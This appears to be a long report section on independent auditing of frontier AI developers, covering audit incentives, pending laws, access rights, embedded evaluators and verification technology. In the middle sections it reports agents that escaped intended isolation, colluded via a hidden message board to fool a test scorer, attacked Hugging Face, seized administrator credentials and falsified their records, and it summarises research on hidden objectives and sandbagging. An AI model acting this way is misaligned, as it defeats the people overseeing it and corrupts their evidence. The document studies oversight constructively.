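The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor each year, who measured their emissions and reported them to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board had the power to close a plant that broke the limits or have its electricity cut off, and to bar an auditor who filed false reports.

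Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board to test new audit rules. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid them a fixed fee, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor threaten to stop paying a strict one. Other technical staff revisited some of the plants without warning the auditor and repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were more accurate.

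Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but by the researchers' own measurements 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants measured, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

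The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board reserved its most severe penalties for extreme cases.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at the same time. The fixed fee also ended competition on price, which may have left auditors with enough money to do the measurements properly. The accuracy bonus began a year later, but any improvement after that could also have come from auditors getting used to the system. Several AI proposals copy only the ban on result-based fees, which the experiment did not test on its own.

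Repeat measurements are probably a powerful deterrent even when they are rare. If a regulator rechecks one finding in five at random, an auditor who has falsified five findings has a 67 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^5). With ten false findings, the chance is 89 per cent. Rechecking works for AI audits when a second team can repeat the check, for instance by rerunning a short test or tracing a claim to its original log.

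This method works less well for an adequacy assessment. The Gujarat auditors' task was much closer to a compliance audit, because they compared a number with a legal limit and nobody asked them whether the limit was low enough to protect people's lungs. If two AI assessors disagree about whether five biologists are enough, a third opinion may not show that either was dishonest.

Better reports help only if the regulator acts on them. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2018, inspectors visited randomly chosen plants about twice as often as usual. They found more violations, but average emissions hardly changed, partly because the extra visits seldom uncovered the extreme polluters that the regulator was willing to punish.

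### What an auditor would have to see

Most outside assessments of AI models rely on public information and products that anyone can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more intrusive audits, in which a third party rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

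The definition covers both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would check a company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Best practice is a useful standard when one company lags behind the others, but if every developer uses the same weak test, they will all meet that standard.

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover deliberate misuse, theft, unintended errors such as false medical information, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and generally concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. So a model that gave thousands of people slightly worse medical advice could pass an assessment under the bill but fail one under the paper's proposal.

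Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the lowest level, which corresponds to the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This may include access to the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and staff interviews.

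Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would accept still fewer of the company's assumptions, but only AAL-4 would let them rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because nobody yet has the techniques or organisations needed for audits at the two highest levels.

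The levels show the limits of present audits. Selective disclosure is a form of deception, so an audit that regulators could order today would reduce the risk of a misleading file but not rule it out. An official who reads "independently audited" in a submission should first ask what level the audit reached.

An audit finding can also be out of date before anyone reads it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly, such as software settings, while auditors would periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as management. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give an assessor seven days to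 report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

The paper has dozens of authors, and being listed does not mean an author endorses every claim. Several work for organisations that test models or insure AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but their employers could benefit if governments required more audits.

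### Laws, bills and promises

Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must normally have qualified outside evaluators test a new model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked early for a suitable evaluator and found none. In such a small field a company could plausibly find no one, but it also judges who is qualified. A public call for evaluators, which the code gives as an example of a proper search, would at least let officials see who had applied.

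In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, offered developers some protection from injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their model. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct to that agency. Enrolment makes auditors easier to identify and complain about, but does not show that they are competent.

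President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Companies cannot be sued for breaking their promises under the accord, so an auditor who met resistance would have no legal power to compel cooperation.

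Anthropic published its own plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), in June, and then turned it into a draft bill that it circulated privately in Congress. Politico published the draft in October. The two documents treat evaluators quite differently. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases, or pay them from a common fund. These ideas closely resemble the Gujarat rules, though the framework offers them as options.

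The draft bill requires evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but sets no standards for them. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Essentially the same thing happened in Gujarat.

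| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The code leaves this to the parties | The model's systemic risks | The AI Office, as far as confidentiality terms allow |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Whether the developer follows its framework, and its internal controls | The developer first, then officials and the public, with redactions |
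| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | Whether the framework, management and safeguards are good enough | Officials and the developer together; the public sees a redacted copy |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases | The developer, the government or a common fund | The developer's risk report, models and safeguards | The public, except for confidential information |
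| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, from registered evaluators | The developer, whatever the result | The developer and its frontier models | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if the risk is imminent |

Anthropic's draft gives evaluators 72 hours from the end of an assessment to report an imminent danger, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that noticed such a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven weeks to report it and still meet the deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the assessor decides that the danger is imminent, even if the assessment is unfinished.

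Anthropic's draft also differs in the next step, because the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics say this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft's defenders can point out that the court requirement also protects developers from officials who want to punish a company for political reasons.

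Bullock called the leaked Anthropic draft bill "pretty reasonable". In remarks that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said that it is better than the FRONTIER Act on access to information and would employ auditors continuously. Continuous auditing makes it harder for a developer to put things in order just before a visit, but it also gives auditors and staff more time to form friendships that could weaken the auditors' independence.

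Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the criticism by promising to revise how the draft treats state law. He wanted it to be clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, as thezvi records in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Both federal proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 315. If Congress passed Anthropic's original version, a system of self-certified evaluators could replace Illinois's audits before they began.

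Neither proposal had become law by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The bill, like those on prior approval, will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it. Anthropic's text was still an early private draft on 5 November, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

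### Finding auditors and keeping them independent

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed because its requirements for audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not exist yet. In its view, someone has to develop those methods before the requirements can be met. Anthropic also concedes that there is no mature group of independent evaluators.

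Supporters reply that firms won't train auditors until somebody has to hire them. The FRONTIER Act tries to ensure that an auditor is available first by delaying adequacy assessments until a year after the department licenses the first organisation able to take on a client. But licensing one small organisation could start the one-year countdown for every very large developer, and developers with a deadline and only one possible supplier would press the department to license more. Assessors may hire specialist subcontractors, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether there were enough firms and how independent they were. Brundage and colleagues also propose a tiered accreditation scheme, so that a firm could qualify in cybersecurity, for example, before it had any expertise in biology.

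After a century, financial auditing has still not fully solved the problem of auditors depending on their clients. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Congress then limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors. The board's staff found serious deficiencies in about 40 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2022 and expected to find them in 46 per cent for 2023, although they select many audits for review because those audits look risky.

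Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Those figures could mean that such a body fails to prevent poor audits, or that it finds faults nobody else would have noticed. Either way, inspection alone is unlikely to end auditors' dependence on their clients, which may be greater in AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but an AI auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove this threat, as long as the developers who contribute to the fund do not control its budget.

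Audits can also turn into checklists. An auditor may confirm that a developer has a policy, a committee and a signed form without asking whether any of them would stop an accident. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case is an example. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. However, another auditor can repeat a checklist and expect the same answers, and the repeat measurements in Gujarat depended on this. A sensible audit might therefore use fixed checks for a developer's factual claims and reserve some time and money for questions that the auditor chooses after seeing the evidence.

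Every auditor with deep access could leak a secret or have a laptop stolen. Outside testers can also cause accidents, as Irregular did when its configuration error gave Claude real internet access. Developers already risk leaks when they share sensitive information with financial auditors and with specialists who test their defences. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or having AI software summarise what the auditors may not read. Those summaries would need checking too, especially if the developer supplied the software. The FRONTIER Act would require security rules for adequacy assessors to be "narrowly tailored", but it does not set this condition for compliance audits.

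Representative Gottheimer's objection that private testers cannot replace government review is still persuasive for tests that require classified knowledge, and Anthropic accepts in its framework that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' work itself. But under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would review a finished model for at most 60 days. An auditor who spent a year at the company could see the failed tests, staff arguments and incidents that preceded the finished model. The METR team to which Anthropic is giving employee-like access might stay that long.

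## Rights of access to models, logs, staff and premises

Outside auditors can check only what a developer shows them, unless the law lets them demand more. An access right is a legal power to examine models, logs or premises directly, or to interview staff. The European Union has had such a right for frontier models since August 2026, but most outsiders who have inspected a developer did so by invitation, on terms the developer had agreed to.

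### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Whether the developer's account is consistent | Whether it is true |
| Queries to the model | How the product performs on the outsider's own tests | Abilities that filters block |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What someone who got past the filters could do | Abilities that appear only after more training |
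| Parameters and internal workings | What the model can do after retraining, and partly how it produces its answers | How the developer tested and used earlier versions |
| Training and evaluation logs | How often tests failed, and what happened in training and internal use | Events nobody logged, and records left out of the search |
| Interviews | What the logs mean, and where other records are | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to mention |
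| Time on the premises | Whether the records are complete, and whether people follow procedures | Systems the visitor has no permission to open |

The table lists kinds of access roughly from weakest to strongest, but the best kind depends on the claim being checked. An official needs access to the model to find out whether it can write malicious software. To find out whether the company ignored a warning in March, the official needs access to its logs and staff, and a copy of the model's parameters would not help.

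*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access adds the parameters and the calculations behind each answer. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing which wording might get past a safeguard. The auditor can also retrain the model a little to find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to show it. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and internal test results.

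For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

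In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether auditors could recognise models that researchers had trained to hide their abilities. The auditors could not do so reliably from either the models' answers or their internal workings. Retraining consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could raise false alarms. Access to the parameters therefore helped auditors more when they retrained the models than when they inspected them.

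Developers can give evaluators more than ordinary user access without handing over a model's parameters. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI kept the parameters on its own servers but let METR query a version without safeguards and read its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR similar access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers can therefore share unreleased models with outsiders when they choose to.

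The timing of access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model, and models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company. It provides this service, but the Hugging Face investigation supports much of its argument.

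### Six days at OpenAI

On 26 August, OpenAI and a small team of outsiders published separate reports on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outsiders' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed a compromise of its own systems. Agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, and another internal model had found a signing key left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.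 These admissions are damaging, but *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of the models' own reasoning, so readers had to accept the company's interpretation of what the agents were trying to do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They could read the agents' reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

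They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised inside a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from each other. Many of them had received hacking tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Some also practised falsifying their own records because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved each task.

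The investigators' data improved between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. An official with only the first set of transcripts could not have run this check, because it also required a copy of the message board.

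The investigators also used the extra visits to correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, when it was actually the name of the agent that coordinated much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of two days, the final report would probably have included this error.

Even if the logs had been complete, the three investigators could not have read them all themselves. Many transcripts were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long, and reading one million tokens at a normal speed takes about 52 hours. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, which also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A regulator with the same legal access but without that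 computing budget would have learned much less.

Wijk and colleagues' AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

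Wijk and colleagues could not query the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not recreate the conditions of the attack and test what would have changed the model's behaviour. Agents had falsified actions in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. These all appeared to be small experiments, but more successful tampering might have left no trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out.

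The agreed scope also excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, its repair plans and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR believes a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its root causes and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the investigators examined one of them.

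OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but the company allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the others. They stated that no unexplained redaction was important to their conclusions.

The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candour makes the report more credible. But inspectors with a legal right to return would not depend on invitations, so they would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

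Hugging Face had evidence of the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI's records could show what the agents were trying to achieve. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz slightly overstates the problem in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, when he writes that people outside the laboratories had no way to discover, reproduce or verify the summer's incidents.

### Access by invitation

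Governments have also depended on developers to offer access. In May 2026, before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against these companies, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. A spokesman avoided saying whether officials had asked for it. A government that relies on offers will tend to test the models of the most cooperative company, which may not be the models that most need testing.

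The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had better access than almost any other public body, and in May it was the only one in Europe that could test Mythos directly. It lost some of that access in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models until US authorities had tested them. Neither company responded when ITPro asked them to confirm the report. They launched the models on 22 September.

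The exclusion was partial. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

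AISI's experience shows that even an expert tester with good relationships can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. It listed the lack of legal powers to obtain that access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and pause risky training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Keeping the two bodies apart could help AISI stay on good terms with developers, though companies might share less with its scientists if they expected the regulator to see everything.

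### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees can talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how Anthropic designs its models.

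METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. These terms are much better than the Hugging Face terms, which let OpenAI redact anything that was not public. The excluded design details could still matter if METR wanted to know why a model behaved as it did.

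Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Organisations in the middle tier can too, but they get less access. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers told only that an outside organisation "evaluated" a Claude model therefore can't tell whether Anthropic could have blocked the findings.

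Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for that work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A dispute with Anthropic could therefore put that joint business at risk, as well as Accenture's evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

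On 16 November, OpenAI named four AI research groups as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives each group a defined project.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can interview |
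| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

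In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI allows access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models. This is far more access than being able to query a finished product. METR's assignment is particularly useful because it can look for training failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

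Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

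Employees may hesitate to speak to assessors even if OpenAI approves them. In October the company dismissed three people for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, researchers now have a reason to be cautious about mentioning a failed test to an assessor.

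Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. However, Apollo negotiated a useful safeguard. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency". The right cannot force OpenAI to reveal anything, but it lets readers know that something is missing and treat the refusal as evidence, which they can't do with ordinary silence.

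Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising this work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. One claim in its OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would disprove this claim, whereas a general review of "alignment" might end without a clear answer. The method's weakness is that evaluators test only claims the developer has agreed to.

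Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since employees do not normally need permission to talk to colleagues. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo's work is due to last four months and will finish in mid-March 2027 if it began with the announcement.

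### Powers to compel access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained under Article 91 are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The Commission can request access to the model through queries or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Implementing rules govern how evaluations run and how the Commission chooses those experts.

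This power covers several rows of the access table, but the article does not itself allow officials to interview staff or search premises. If officials suspected that a developer had left failed tests out of its reply, they could test the model themselves, but they would need other powers to search the company's computers for the missing results.

No compulsory evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. The Commission may not yet have been ready to run one. The German trade site etailment reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The power could have some effect even if it is never used, because a company may cooperate more readily when it knows that officials could compel it.

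Britain may gain broader powers. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests. The clause could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, a British energy company uses its model. It might not cover a model that a foreign developer uses only internally, because it depends on use by an essential service. Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had almost no time to examine it.

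Two US Senate bills would have officials examine the model itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Department of Energy test models against attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and arrange classified assessments by outside experts where feasible. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on 21 July 2026. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the NSA a model's parameters and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The software matters because the same parameters can behave differently with other settings and tools.

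| | What officials could examine | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model, by queries or other technical means, including source code | When documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK clause | AI companies and their models | Secondary legislation would supply the details | Sanctions |
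| S. 2938 | Code, training data, parameters and details of training | On request | A ban on deployment, and at least $1 million a day |
| S. 5061 | Parameters, settings and supporting software | At least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day while the model stays available, after seven days' notice |

At the minimum rate, a developer that ignored S. 5061 for a year would pay about $36.5 million in penalties, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. The Attorney General could ask for more. The bill would also open an NSA test facility to independent researchers at subsidised rates, but it would limit what they could publish. Researchers might then find a serious weakness that the public never hears about, although secrecy would sometimes be justified while the developer fixed it.

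S. 2938 covers training data and details of the training process, so it would give officials more information about a model's history than S. 5061. Neither bill clearly entitles officials to the record that mattered most in the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts of agents at work inside the company. Officials could argue that transcripts are "materials and information necessary" to the programme under S. 2938, but a developer might disagree. Both bills will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes them.

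A foreign regulator's legal right of access also does not bind the developer's own government, which can delay access with export controls, as the US government did with Mythos. If British or EU regulators demand a model that the US government has forbidden the company to share, the company will have to break one side's rules, and it will probably obey the government of the country where its staff and data centres are. Agreements with the US government may therefore be as valuable to foreign regulators as powers over the companies.

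### Cloud providers' records and technical proofs

Other companies hold some of the evidence about a developer. Cloud providers, which rent computing power to developers, know how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for that use. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 10^25 operations over 29 days, which would take 10,000 chips of the kind described earlier. If its cloud provider's records show that it used 30,000 such chips throughout, officials would have reason to ask what the other 20,000 were used for. There may be an innocent explanation, since developers also use chips for experiments and to serve customers.

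Governments have considered collecting such records. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could be used maliciously, but President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal a year later. S. 2938 would require the Department of Energy to outline plans for automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing for Congress to consider, but it would not set up the monitoring itself.

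Cloud providers' records show how much computing a developer used but reveal little about its purpose, particularly if the developer encrypts its work. The providers are also not fully independent of developers. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, while Google and Meta run their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. After an incident, providers of other services may hold more revealing evidence. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack shared files through an outside service, whose operator could check its own logs without OpenAI's help.

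Technical proofs could let officials check a computation without seeing all of it. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The auditor supplies an encrypted test and the developer supplies an encrypted model. The processor runs the test on the model without revealing the questions to the developer or the parameters to the auditor. It then uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement containing the result and a hash of both the test and the model. An official can check the signature.

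*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) presents a prototype of this kind that uses Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. An important weakness is that the developer usually owns the computers or has access to them. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from such processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, in an attack called TEE.fail. A developer with these keys could sign false results.

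Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it, do not rely on sealed hardware. But they are still very slow. The system in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and a single agent in the Hugging Face incident could produce millions of tokens.

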